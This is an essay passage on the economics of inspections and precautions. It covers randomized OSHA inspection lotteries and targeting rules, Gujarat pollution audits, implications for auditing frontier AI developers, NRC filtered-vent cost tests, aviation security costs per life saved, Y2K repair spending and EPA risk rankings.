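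Inspectors also miss defects. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers a company with 20 safeguards for personal data and an auditor who examines eight of them each year and spots a defect in an examined safeguard 80 percent of the time. The chance of catching a particular defect is 8/20 × 0.8, or 32 percent, in one audit and about 69 percent over three. The book concludes that regulators should improve detection and targeting instead of adding auditors, because automated checks cost almost nothing to repeat. But in its example, perfect detection would raise the yearly chance only to 40 percent, while examining all 20 safeguards would raise it to 80 percent, so the advice holds only if the extra examinations are expensive.

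Firms can respond only to the audit risk they believe they face. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) notes that the usual threshold assumes the agency commits to an audit rate that everyone can see. If the rate is hidden and firms underestimate it, the agency gets less deterrence than it pays for. Publishing the overall rate avoids this, and keeping the date of each visit secret stops firms from cleaning up just before the inspector arrives.

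### When cheating protects other cheats

The chance of being caught also depends on how many others cheat. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, model an agency that pays people based on what they report about themselves and can check only some of the reports.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a benefit. The top category pays $3,000, the next pays $2,000, and anyone caught lying loses $5,000. Someone in the second category gains $1,000 by claiming to be in the top one, so the lie pays unless the chance of an audit is above 20 percent. If all 1,000 people claim the top category, the agency needs more than 200 audits to reach that figure. In general,

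Threshold budget = number of people × (top payment − next payment) / penalty

With 200 audits or fewer, universal lying is stable however the agency divides them, because no applicant would gain by being the only honest one. With slightly more, the agency can rule out this outcome by committing in advance to focus its audits on the top category whenever suspiciously many people claim it. An agency just below the threshold may benefit greatly from a few extra auditors, while one far below it could double its staff without making applicants more honest.

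Penalties can replace audits in this model. Doubling the loss to $10,000 halves the threshold to 100 audits. Das and colleagues also find cases in which the agency should tolerate some lying. If nearly everyone belongs in the top category, checking them all costs more than paying the few false claims.

The model is pessimistic by design, because it assumes that people settle on whichever stable outcome is worst for the agency. It also assumes there are so many applicants that no single person's report affects anyone else's chance of an audit. Das and colleagues leave the case of few applicants for future work.

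### Random inspections in California

Comparing inspected and uninspected workplaces is a poor way to measure what inspections achieve. As AISP's *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) explains, many inspections follow an accident or a complaint, so inspected sites differ from the rest. They may look worse because they were more dangerous to begin with. They may also seem to improve after the visit because an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more normal one.

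California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some of the workplaces it inspected, which avoids both problems. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Over the next four years, injury claims fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of workers' compensation, which pays injured employees, fell by 26 percent. Together these figures imply that the average claim cost about 18 percent less. ISHN's *OSHA saves lives and jobs* puts the saving at $355,000 per inspected employer, in 2011 dollars.

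In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) said that the researchers had found no reduction in sales, credit ratings, employment or wages. But some firms could be harmed even if the average firm is not. *Heterogeneous Enforcement*, a working paper on OSHA fines, estimates that plants fined more than $100 per worker became 70 percent more likely to close, while plants with low fines became about half as likely to close. This is weaker evidence than the California results because the study matched fined plants with similar unfined ones rather than randomly selecting plants. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the toughest inspections are harmless to firms.

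### The federal lottery

The same three researchers then studied a much larger federal program, Site-Specific Targeting, which OSHA ran in this form from 1999 to 2014. Each year OSHA asked 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries for their injury records. It put roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a primary list and about 7,000 with the next-highest rates on a secondary list. For every 100 full-time workers, workplaces on the primary list averaged 12.8 injuries that kept someone off work or forced a change of duties, compared with 2.3 for all private employers.

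Most local offices could not inspect every workplace on their list. An office entered the number of inspections it could manage, and OSHA's software picked that many workplaces at random. Once an office had finished its primary list, it started on the secondary one in the same way. The researchers could study 16,141 of these lottery entries from the 2001 to 2010 lists.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries (those that keep someone away from work) over five years, a 9 percent reduction. They valued the benefit at about $125,000 per inspection, or 35 times what it cost OSHA. This comparison leaves out what employers spent fixing the hazards, so it isn't a full benefit-cost ratio.

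The estimate of 9 percent adjusts for the fact that the lottery did not fully determine which workplaces OSHA inspected. Being drawn changed injuries by only about 3.5 percent, but by the fourth year after the draw, OSHA had inspected 78 percent of the workplaces it had drawn and 28 percent of the others. The effect of an inspection must therefore be larger than the effect of being drawn, though how much larger depends on how researchers account for late inspections.

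*A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a review by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the study, is more cautious. It relies on the analysis the researchers specified in advance, which found a 4 percent reduction in injuries, or 0.8 per inspection, that was not quite statistically significant. The foundation calls that figure conservative because it makes no allowance for control workplaces that OSHA later inspected. The researchers put the cost of a serious injury at roughly $53,500, so preventing even 0.8 injuries would be worth about $43,000, some 12 times the $3,400 cost of an inspection.

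Other evaluations have had mixed results. The Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* included its own randomized trial and found no statistically significant effects, although the estimates for workplaces on the primary list consistently suggested fewer injuries. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* pooled 12 studies and found a 25 percent lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces. The studies' results varied enormously, and the two newest together showed a reduction of only 11 percent. Inspections of dangerous workplaces probably prevent injuries, and a reduction of around 10 percent is a reasonable guess.

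### Past injuries, predicted injuries or predicted effect

Because OSHA had assigned inspections at random, Johnson and colleagues could also estimate how many injuries it would have prevented by carrying out the same number of inspections elsewhere. They tested three rules for choosing workplaces. The first sends inspectors to the workplaces with the most injuries over the previous four years. The second sends them where machine learning predicts the most injuries if nobody inspects. The third sends them where an inspection is predicted to prevent the most injuries.

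The models used information that OSHA could have assembled, such as injury records, industry, hours worked, earlier inspections and a credit score. The researchers fitted the models to half of the lottery entries and measured the results on the other half, so that memorizing the data could not inflate the results. They repeated this with 250 different splits.

| Targeting rule | Injuries averted, relative to OSHA's actual program |
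|---|---|
| OSHA's program (lottery among workplaces with high injury rates two years earlier) | 1.0 |
| Most past injuries | 1.9 |
| Most predicted injuries | 2.1 |
| Largest predicted effect of an inspection | 2.2 |

According to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, the better rules would have prevented injuries to up to 16,000 workers over the decade, for a social benefit of up to $850 million. The experiment cost only about $153,000 because it used records the government had already collected.

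The simplest rule, averaging injuries over four years, produced three-quarters of the gain. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) explains that injuries at any one workplace fluctuate from year to year. A firm with one freak accident can top a list based on a single year, even if it has already fixed the problem. A four-year average picks out firms that are persistently dangerous.

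Workplace size probably matters too. OSHA ranked workplaces by injuries per worker, while the machine-learning models predicted the number of injuries. A plant with 1,000 workers and a 5 percent injury rate has 50 injuries a year, and one with 50 workers and a 12 percent rate has six. An inspection that prevents 9 percent of injuries would prevent 4.5 a year at the large plant and about 0.5 at the small one. But large plants take longer to inspect, and the comparison holds the number of inspections constant, not the hours they take. The gain per hour of inspectors' time is therefore likely to be smaller than the table suggests. Targeting by number of injuries would also send fewer inspectors to small, dangerous firms.

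In theory, inspectors should go where an inspection is predicted to prevent the most injuries, but choosing workplaces this way was barely better than choosing those with the most predicted injuries. In a further test on the 2007 to 2010 lists, choosing by predicted injuries did better. Inspections prevented 0.8 to 1.0 injuries a year at the workplaces with the most predicted injuries, and 0.6 to 0.7 at those with the largest predicted effect. Both differences are too small to establish which rule is better.

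This result is consistent with comparing measures by what they achieve. OSHA was applying one measure, at a broadly similar cost, to thousands of workplaces. If an inspection removes roughly the same share of injuries everywhere, then r is nearly constant in the formula p × L × r × s, and a visit does the most good at the workplaces with the largest expected loss. But the cost per life saved varied by a factor of hundreds among Morrall's rules, so the size of a risk was a poor guide to where money would do the most good. An agency can reasonably use the size of a risk to decide where to send inspectors, but not to decide whether to spend money on inspectors or on something else.

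Choosing by effect is also harder because nobody can observe a visit's effect on a single workplace, only what happened with or without the visit. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, examined this problem using data from five randomized trials, covering aid to very poor families in India, job training, class sizes, acupuncture for headaches and licorice for sore throats after surgery. People at high risk tended to benefit more, but with a great deal of unexplained variation. When the researchers gave their models part of the outcome data in advance, to imitate very accurate predictions, targeting by effect was much better than targeting by risk. With the data the trials actually collected, the predictions were mostly too inaccurate to achieve that gain.

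OSHA has moved only partway in this direction. ISHN's *OSHA Updates Inspection Program For Workplaces With Highest Injury, Illness Rates* (2025) reports that the agency updated its targeting program to focus on workplaces with high recorded rates of injury and illness. The law firm Ogletree notes that a workplace can also be put on the list for rising rates or for failing to submit data.

### Did the threat of inspection matter?

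All these estimates concern workplaces that inspectors visited. Under the deterrence condition, the threat of a visit should also improve safety at workplaces they don't visit. If it does, a new targeting rule could make firms less careful when they no longer expect a visit.

Johnson and colleagues looked for such an effect among workplaces just above and just below the cutoff for the primary list. Being just above the cutoff raised the chance of an inspection within two years by 31 percentage points. Among workplaces that were not inspected, those above the cutoff had no fewer injuries the following year than those below it. The researchers also found no sign that employers were underreporting injuries to stay under the cutoff.

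This is weaker evidence against deterrence than it first appears. Employers could hardly respond to the threat of inspection, because OSHA did not tell them they were on the list until an inspector arrived unannounced, and the cutoffs changed from year to year. The main estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a fall in injuries of about 11 percent, which is larger than the effect of an inspection itself.

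If OSHA published a fixed formula, employers would have more reason to manipulate the numbers that go into it. Keeping some visits random would reduce that incentive, because no employer could be sure of avoiding an inspector. It would also preserve the comparison group that made it possible to discover better rules.

### Doubling inspections in Gujarat

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment on what happens when an agency adds inspections without choosing where they go. The researchers worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat on a sample of 960 industrial plants. They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group and required that the extra visits be assigned at random.

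The plants in the treatment group were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards, but their compliance rose only slightly.

The reason seems to be that officials already focused on the plants they expected to be the dirtiest. When left to choose, they might visit these plants ten times a year, while they visited half of all plants less than once a year. The extra random visits went mostly to plants that were not extreme polluters. Duflo and colleagues estimate from their model that inspections chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have.

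The penalties also help to explain the result. In a 2014 version of the paper, which drew on 10,000 interactions between plants and the regulator, Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator largely reserved costly sanctions for extreme polluters. A plant slightly over the limit could expect little more than a citation, so doubling its chance of being caught would do little to deter it.

Random inspections appear to work better in the United States partly because OSHA held its lottery among workplaces it had already identified as dangerous. The Gujarat officials' judgment helped in the same way, by keeping inspectors away from plants where they would find little. But the researchers concluded that the regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

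### Who pays the auditor

Governments short of inspectors often require firms to hire private auditors. Gujarat did this for its more polluting plants, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer.

In 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan published a second experiment in the state, which changed those incentives for a random group of plants. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to these plants and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements to check them, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings.

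Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particle pollution, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new terms were 80 percent less likely to report a violating plant as compliant. The plants then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

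The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether random assignment, central payment or repeated measurements helped most. The reform also needed a regulator that would act on the auditors' findings. But it reduced pollution where doubling the number of official inspections had achieved little, and plants could still pay for the audits by contributing to the central fund.

### What carries over to AI developers

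Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, so a regulator could plausibly inspect all of them. The collapse into universal cheating that Das and colleagues describe depends on there being so many firms that the agency can check only a fraction. With six developers and a competent team for each, the scarce resource would be the time experts can spend inside each company, and targeting would mean choosing which models, safeguards and internal uses to examine.

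Such small numbers make it hard to learn from experiments. The federal lottery had more than 16,000 entries, and its result was still close to the threshold of statistical significance. If developers' records varied as much from one another, a lottery among 16 developers would have a margin of error about 30 times as wide, so it could easily fail to detect that an inspection regime had halved the number of incidents. Regulators could instead run lotteries among smaller units than developers, for example to choose which safeguards to test or which model releases get a second review.

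AI systems also change faster than warehouses. OSHA could use injury records from two years earlier, but test results that old would describe models that an AI developer's customers may no longer use. A 69 percent chance of catching a defect over three annual audits is also of little use when the company replaces the system after six months, so inspections would have to be timed to major releases and large internal deployments more than to fixed dates.

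The largest difficulty is predicting harm that rarely happens. The uninspected workplaces in the federal lottery averaged nearly five serious injuries a year, which gave the prediction models plenty of data, but an AI developer could take a grave risk for years without a visible accident. Workplace regulators face a milder version of this problem. The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013) warns that targeting by injury rate misses firms that expose workers to dangers "that have not yet caused grave harm", and suggests financial turmoil and breaches of other rules as possible warning signs. For AI, the equivalents might be security breaches, skipped tests, near misses and departures from a company's own safety policy. Nobody yet knows how well any of these predict a catastrophe, and a regulator that punished companies for reporting them would soon receive fewer reports.

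The deterrence condition also applies to AI developers, but the sums are different. If skipping a month of testing lets a company reach the market first and earn an extra $100 million, a $10 million fine will not deter it even when detection is certain. The power to delay or withdraw a product may be a stronger threat. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models a similar penalty for machine unlearning, the removal of particular data's influence from a trained model. A developer that fails an audit pays a fine and also has to correct the trained model, which makes it less useful. The paper assumes that the auditor already knows the relevant characteristics of the system, for instance from a public register, but an auditor of a frontier developer would often know much less than the company. No penalty is adequate for the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay for the damage and the punishment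 would come too late. Inspectors therefore have to find the violation before the harm occurs.

The finding about private auditors probably transfers best to AI. An AI company that selects its own outside evaluators, pays them and decides what they may see gives them the same reason for leniency as a Gujarat factory gave its auditors. A regulator could collect a fee from every developer and assign the evaluators itself, although with few qualified teams it might have to rotate them instead of assigning them at random. Checking their work would be harder than in Gujarat, where a second technician could measure the same chimney's emissions and compare the reading with a legal limit. Two competent teams can honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous, so regulators would first need to specify some tests precisely enough for a second team to repeat them.

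## Cost tests in nuclear safety, aviation security and the Y2K repair

Meltdowns and hijackings are too rare to study with the kind of experiment that measured the effect of OSHA's inspections. Governments have still had to decide how much to spend on preventing them, and analysts have published enough of the calculations to show which assumptions mattered.

### The American rule on existing reactors

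The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American nuclear plants, most of which have been running for decades. Under the federal rule on backfitting, or changing a plant that already has a license, the NRC may normally require a change only if it brings a "substantial increase in the overall protection of the public health and safety" that justifies the cost (eCFR). A $500 valve that prevented $1,000 of harm would be worth its cost, but the NRC could not normally require it because the safety gain would be too small.

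The main exception is for changes that a plant needs in order to protect the public adequately, for which the NRC may not consider costs. A federal appeals court struck down an earlier version of the rule in 1987 because it improperly allowed the NRC to consider costs, according to ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987). The commission adopted a revised version the next year. Whether costs count therefore depends largely on whether the commissioners regard a measure as necessary for adequate protection or as an improvement beyond it.

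To compare radiation with dollars, the NRC puts a price on each person-rem, which is one rem of radiation dose to one person. If 1,000 people each receive a tenth of a rem, their collective dose is 100 person-rem. In 1995 the NRC derived the price from the value of a statistical life and the risk of cancer and other serious harm:

$3 million × 0.00073 health effects per person-rem = $2,190

It rounded this to $2,000, so sparing a town 100 person-rem counts as a benefit of $200,000.

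### Filtered vents after Fukushima

A reactor's containment is meant to hold in radioactive material if the fuel melts. Steam and hydrogen can build up inside until the containment fails, so operators need a vent to release the pressure. At Japan's Fukushima Dai-ichi plant in 2011, a tsunami knocked out the power, three reactor cores melted, and operators struggled to open the vents. Hydrogen then exploded in the reactor buildings.

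Engineers had worried for years about the Mark I and Mark II containments at thirty-one American reactors. An earlier study of one Mark I plant estimated a roughly 75 percent chance that its containment would fail after a meltdown.

In 2012 the NRC required reliable vents on these reactors. It did not weigh their cost because it considered them necessary for adequate protection. But the vents did not have to work after the core had melted, and opening them then would release radioactive material. Later that year *Evaluation of Options*, a paper by the NRC's staff, compared two upgrades. Vents that could survive a meltdown would cost about $2 million per reactor, and adding filters would raise that to about $15 million, plus maintenance.

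The staff estimated that each reactor had a 1 in 50,000 chance each year of an accident in which the upgrades would help. At that probability, a filtered vent would cut the public's expected dose from 10.2 to 2.0 person-rem a year. The 8.2 person-rem avoided are worth $16,400 a year, or a discounted $290,000 (at 3 percent) over the 25 years left on the average license. The staff valued workers' health and property in a similar way.

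| Per reactor | Vent without filter | Vent with filter | Added by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | $150,000 | $290,000 | $140,000 |
| Workers' health | $11,000 | $19,000 | $8,000 |
| Property off the site | $348,000 | $600,000 | $252,000 |
| Property on the site | $268,000 | $430,000 | $162,000 |
| Total benefit | $777,000 | $1,339,000 | $562,000 |
| Total cost | $2,027,000 | $16,127,000 | $14,100,000 |
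| Benefit per dollar | $0.38 | $0.08 | $0.04 |
| Break-even probability of an accident, per year | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 4,200 | 1 in 2,000 |

Neither upgrade passes the cost test on these figures. The last column is the strongest evidence against the filter, because the NRC could require the vent alone. The filter would be worth adding only if accidents were about 25 times as likely as the staff estimated, or one every 64 years across the 31 reactors instead of one every 1,600.

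The staff were considering doubling the value of a person-rem to $4,000, but this would hardly have changed the result, because health makes up less than a quarter of the filtered vent's benefits. The estimate of property damage matters much more. In one of the main scenarios, the accident contaminated 72 square kilometers and did $850 million of damage outside the plant. In a pessimistic simulation, where the plant's water pools and sprays trapped little of the radioactive material, the economic loss was $33 billion. With that loss, a filtered vent would prevent nearly $15 million of harm per reactor, almost as much as the staff estimated it would cost. Power Magazine reported estimates of $30 million or more for the equipment, at least double the staff's figure.

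The staff recommended filters anyway, for reasons they could not express in money. One was defense in depth, the principle that a plant should have several barriers so that the failure of one does not cause a disaster. The staff also expected operators to open a vent more readily if they knew it had a filter, and they noted that most other countries with such reactors had required filters or planned to. In the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis and Backfitting for the Consideration of Additional Requirements*, they estimated that costs exceeded the priced benefits by $430 million to $630 million for all 31 reactors, so the unpriced benefits had to be worth at least that much to justify the filters.

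Some of these arguments identify real benefits, since the calculation left out accidents at several reactors at once, as happened at Fukushima. Others partly double-count a benefit, because the calculation already included the chance that the containment would fail. The staff also treated uncertainty about accident rates as a reason to act, but the true rate could be higher or lower than their estimate. Uncertainty strengthens the case for the filter only if the average of the plausible rates is above the staff's best estimate.

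In March 2013 the commissioners ordered the vents for all 31 reactors and gave the staff a year to prepare the technical basis for a possible rule on filters, according to ENR's *NRC Moves on a Post-Fukushima Recommendation*. *NRC Commissioners vote down their staff recommendation*, by the campaign group Beyond Nuclear, reports that they voted 4 to 1 against ordering filters immediately, with only the chair, Allison Macfarlane, in favor. Three of the four opponents preferred the slower process of writing a rule. In August 2015 the commissioners voted 3 to 1 against asking for public comment on a filter rule, according to a statement by Senator Edward Markey, a supporter of filters, in TMIA's *Markey* (2015).

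The unfiltered vents had also failed the monetary cost-benefit test, but the NRC lists its order for them as a cost-justified improvement, partly because of defense in depth. The calculation showed how highly the commissioners had to value the unpriced benefits to justify each option, though it did not settle either decision. The gap was about $1.25 million per reactor for the vent alone and almost $15 million for the vent with a filter.

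### Gross disproportion in Britain

British law puts the burden of proof on the company. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Courts take the meaning of that phrase from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. An American regulator, by contrast, has to show that a backfit is worth its cost. This difference can decide a case when nobody knows the probability of an accident.

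Neither the law nor the courts have set a number for gross disproportion. In the 1980s, the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's safety regulator, suggested to the Sizewell B nuclear plant inquiry that costs could be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers. For risks to the public, it suggested a factor of two where the risk was low and ten where it was high.

On the American staff's figures, the unfiltered vent costs 2.6 times its benefits. It would be compulsory under a test that requires measures costing up to ten times their benefits, but not if the limit were two. The filter costs 25 times the benefits it adds, so even the British test would not require it unless the regulator rejected the American estimates of accident rates or damage.

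A high factor protects people when analysts have underestimated a risk. But a factor of ten also allows £10 million of spending to prevent £1 million of harm, regardless of what else the money could have been used for. As with Breyer's waste dump, this matters more for a state-owned operator or a public hospital than for a private company, because the public body has to take the money from something else.

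### Cockpit doors and air marshals

Air travel offers a clearer comparison, because two of the measures that the United States adopted after the attacks of September 11, 2001 protect against the same threat. In *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures* (2008), the engineer Mark Stewart and the political scientist John Mueller compared hardened cockpit doors with air marshals, the armed officers who travel among the passengers.

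The doors cost airlines $30,000 to $50,000 each. Stewart and Mueller put the total, including the extra fuel for carrying them, at about $40 million a year. The air marshals cost the government $719 million in 2007, and airlines lost another $195 million a year by giving them free seats, usually in first class. That comes to about $900 million.

To estimate the benefit, Stewart and Mueller assumed that without the new security measures terrorists would repeat the 2001 attacks every ten years, killing 300 people a year on average. They thought better intelligence and airport screening would remove half of this risk. They divided the other half equally among the doors, the air marshals, and passengers and crew who fight back, which gave each a sixth of the total. But marshals can only help on the flights they take. Officials said marshals covered "more than 5 percent" of flights, and Stewart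 and Mueller used 10 percent in case the marshals could pick out the riskier ones.

| | Hardened cockpit doors | Air marshals |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | $40 million | $900 million |
| Share of the risk removed | 16.67% | 1.67% |
| Lives saved per year | 50 | 5 |
| Cost per life saved | $800,000 | $180 million |
| Share needed for a cost of $10 million per life saved | 1.33% | 30% |

The equal division is a guess, but large changes to it don't alter the conclusion. If screening stops 80 percent of attacks instead of 50, the cost per life saved rises to $2 million for the doors and $450 million for the marshals. If the marshals are the only measure that works, they still cost $30 million per life saved.

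The ranking does not depend on how often terrorists would attack, either. Both measures guard against the same attacks, so halving the attack rate doubles the cost per life saved for each and does not change the ratio between them. Marshals cost 22.5 times as much as the doors, so they would have to remove 22.5 times as much of the risk to achieve the same cost per life saved. That is impossible if the doors remove more than about 4.5 percent of the risk.

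Stewart and Mueller made a more serious omission by counting only deaths. If each attack also did $100 billion of damage, the annual damage without the new measures would average $10 billion. The doors would prevent $1.67 billion of it a year and the marshals $167 million. At $10 million per life, the lives the marshals save are worth another $50 million, so the marshals' total benefit is still less than a quarter of their cost.

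Fighting back costs nothing and may be the most effective of the three measures. In earlier hijackings, crews had cooperated because most hijackers wanted to negotiate. On September 11, once the passengers on the fourth plane heard about the other attacks, they fought the hijackers, and later hijackers could expect the same.

In a 2018 update covering more of the security system, Stewart and Mueller found that dogs and the task forces that investigate terrorism passed a cost-benefit test. Air marshals still failed, and so did the officers who watch passengers for suspicious behavior. The two programs together cost nearly $1.3 billion a year.

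### How many attacks would justify the spending?

For American homeland security as a whole, Stewart and Mueller estimated in 2008 that the extra federal spending since 2001 had cost $64 million to $600 million per life saved. In their book *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), they calculated a break-even number of attacks, much as RAND later did for AI disasters. By then the extra spending came to about $75 billion a year. If it stopped 45 percent of attacks and each attack would have done $100 million of damage, the break-even number is

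$75 billion / ($100 million × 0.45) = 1,667 attacks a year

or more than four a day. Their example of such an attack was the car bomb that failed to explode in New York's Times Square in 2010.

The number depends heavily on the size of the attack. One attack every 14 months would be enough if each caused $200 billion in losses, and one every 30 years if each was a nuclear bombing that did $5 trillion of damage. Someone who thinks the money mainly prevents nuclear terrorism could accept the arithmetic and still support the spending, but would have to explain why so much of it goes to guarding against smaller attacks.

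The break-even figure of 1,667 attacks includes any that the spending deterred. Defenders of the spending often reply that deterred attacks are invisible, but they still have to believe that there would have been attacks on that scale without it. Air marshals had made 59 arrests by 2007, none of them related to terrorism, but this does not show that they had no effect, because they may have deterred terrorists from trying.

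Attacks on shopping centers and trains were uncommon in the United States, which is also some indirect evidence that aviation security was not deterring thousands of attackers. These targets have much less security than aircraft, so if only security had been stopping thousands of people, many should have attacked there instead. If deterred terrorists do switch targets, aircraft security also saves fewer lives than the calculation suggests, because some of the deaths happen elsewhere.

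Officials have little reason to cut a program that fails such tests. A Cato Institute policy paper argues that they are too afraid of the public's reaction if they relax a security measure. Officials will rarely be blamed for the waste if they keep an unnecessary program, but they may lose their jobs if they cancel it just before an attack.

### The Y2K repair

For decades, programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would have read the year 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent the late 1990s finding and repairing the affected systems, but nobody kept proper accounts of this Y2K repair. *Y2K Aftermath*, the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem (2000), puts the cost at about $100 billion for the United States, including more than $8 billion spent by the federal government. Worldwide estimates ran from about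 $300 billion to $500 billion, according to Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste*.

Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000. Some Medicare payments were late, some credit card companies billed customers twice, a spy satellite system worked poorly for a time, and the Hong Kong Futures Exchange had an outage. There were probably more failures than were reported, since organizations had no reason to publicize them. The committee noted that 32 countries officially reported no incidents even though reliable news services had described problems in many of them. The committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, said in Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* that some people had later denied failures out of embarrassment.

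The committee concluded that the spending had been necessary. It based this conclusion mainly on testimony from 1998 and early 1999, before anyone knew the outcome. It had also spent those years urging organizations to act. Slate found that no government, company or university had since investigated whether the money was well spent.

The best evidence that the repair mattered comes from individual programs. Programmers could set a computer's clock forward and see what failed. In Computerworld's *Did IS Spend Too Much on Y2K Bug Fix*, a vice president at the insurer Amerisure said the code his company examined would certainly have failed without repairs. One American state reportedly left three computers unrepaired, and all three shut down on January 1. But setting a clock forward can only show that a billing program would have crashed, not how much harm the crash would have done or how long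 a programmer would have needed to fix it.

Skeptics of the spending on Y2K repairs point to the countries that spent less. The Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds* reported that in September 1999 the Senate committee was particularly concerned about breakdowns in China, Russia and Italy. None of the three had a serious disruption. The committee and The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) offered several explanations, including that poorer countries depended less on computers and were more used to coping with breakdowns.

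That explanation is reasonable for Russia but weaker for Italy. The committee also noted that countries that started late could use diagnostic tools and experience from the United States, so some of the American spending helped with repairs elsewhere. Comparing Italy with the United States therefore does not show what would have happened if everyone had done as little as Italy. Some latecomers set their computers' clocks back or had extra staff ready to run equipment by hand. This partly supports the skeptics, because it suggests that cheap precautions could replace some of the expensive ones.

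Another sign of overspending comes from embedded chips, the small processors inside machines such as pumps and elevators. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2 to 3 percent of them to fail. Tests at the end of 1999 lowered the estimate to 0.001 percent, at least 2,000 times lower. If organizations had tested a sample of chips two years earlier, they could have moved much of the effort spent on chips to software.

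The repair as a whole could therefore have been worthwhile even if the last part of it was wasteful. The $100 billion was about 1 percent of a year's American output, and leaving the systems of every bank, hospital and power company unrepaired could plausibly have cost more. The true cost of the repair was also lower than $100 billion, because many organizations used the money to replace old systems that they would have had to replace soon anyway. These points do not show that the final $10 billion prevented $10 billion of harm.

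### What a quiet record cannot show

Years without an accident reveal little about the safety of reactors, as would be true of advanced AI. If the NRC staff were right about accident rates, the 31 reactors have a 98.5 percent chance of going 25 years without such an accident. If accidents are ten times as likely as the staff thought, the chance is still 86 percent. Twenty-five years without an accident would therefore be only slight evidence for the lower rate, and no evidence about filters, which do nothing until a core melts.

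The seven years without a repeat of September 11 that had passed when Stewart and Mueller wrote also don't show that the new security measures worked. They assumed that without the measures there would be one such attack every ten years. At that rate, there was a 50 percent chance of seven years without an attack even if the measures achieved nothing. The Y2K repair happened only once, and no one can observe how the world would have fared without it.

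By contrast, the harm a precaution causes can be obvious. In 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit. The hardened door kept the captain from getting back in, and the co-pilot flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. Because nobody can identify any passenger whom such a door has saved from a hijacker, a government that relied only on known deaths could remove a measure that saves more people than it kills.

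Engineers can still learn a good deal without waiting for a disaster. They can try to break down a cockpit door, blow contaminated steam through a filter, or leave a few unimportant computers unrepaired. Such tests help to estimate how much of a risk a measure removes, and they usually cost little compared with the measure itself. But engineers can't learn from them how often hijackers would have tried the door or how often a core will melt. Governments have to estimate those probabilities from models and expert judgment.

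## What experts judge likely and what they judge would work

When a harm is too rare to estimate its probability from past cases, governments ask experts. They usually ask how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, which gives an estimate of p × L. They much less often ask how much of the risk a particular measure would remove (r), or whether anyone would adopt and enforce it (s). An expert on a risk may know little about its remedies. A virologist, for example, may have a good idea how often new viruses pass from animals to people but no idea whether a ban on live-animal markets would last.

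### The EPA ranks its own problems

In 1986 and 1987, about 75 managers and experts at the EPA compared 31 environmental problems, from pesticide residues to the thinning ozone layer. The agency published the results as *Unfinished Business* (1987). Morgenstern (1987), the director of the office responsible, described the method in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*. Four groups worked for nine months and ranked the problems separately by cancer, other illness, ecological damage, and "welfare" losses such as poor visibility and damaged materials. They did not try to combine the four rankings.

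The groups had to guess more than they had expected. They had good data on about 30 hazardous air pollutants, for example, but hundreds or thousands of other chemicals might belong on the list. The 30 could have been a small part of the problem, or the EPA could have studied them first because they were the worst.

Morgenstern compared the rankings with the agency's efforts and with national opinion polls.

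| Problem | Risk, as ranked by staff | EPA effort | Public concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor radon | High for health | Low | Low |
| Other indoor air pollution | High for health | Low | Low |
| Global warming | High for ecology and welfare | Low | Low |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for health | Low | Medium |
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |

The EPA's priorities matched public concern better than they matched its own experts' ranking. GAO, Congress's audit office, attributed this partly to the dozen or so environmental statutes, each with its own standards, which left the EPA little freedom to move money between problems. Limits on the EPA's authority also explain some of the mismatch. Protecting workers from chemicals was mainly OSHA's job, and the EPA had no clear legal authority over indoor air.

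The staff ranked the risks that remained under existing controls. Water pollution from factories posed less risk partly because the EPA had spent years controlling it, and the risk might have returned if the agency had moved the money elsewhere. Morgenstern thought this reasoning did not apply to hazardous waste, where the risks appeared low even without much past effort.

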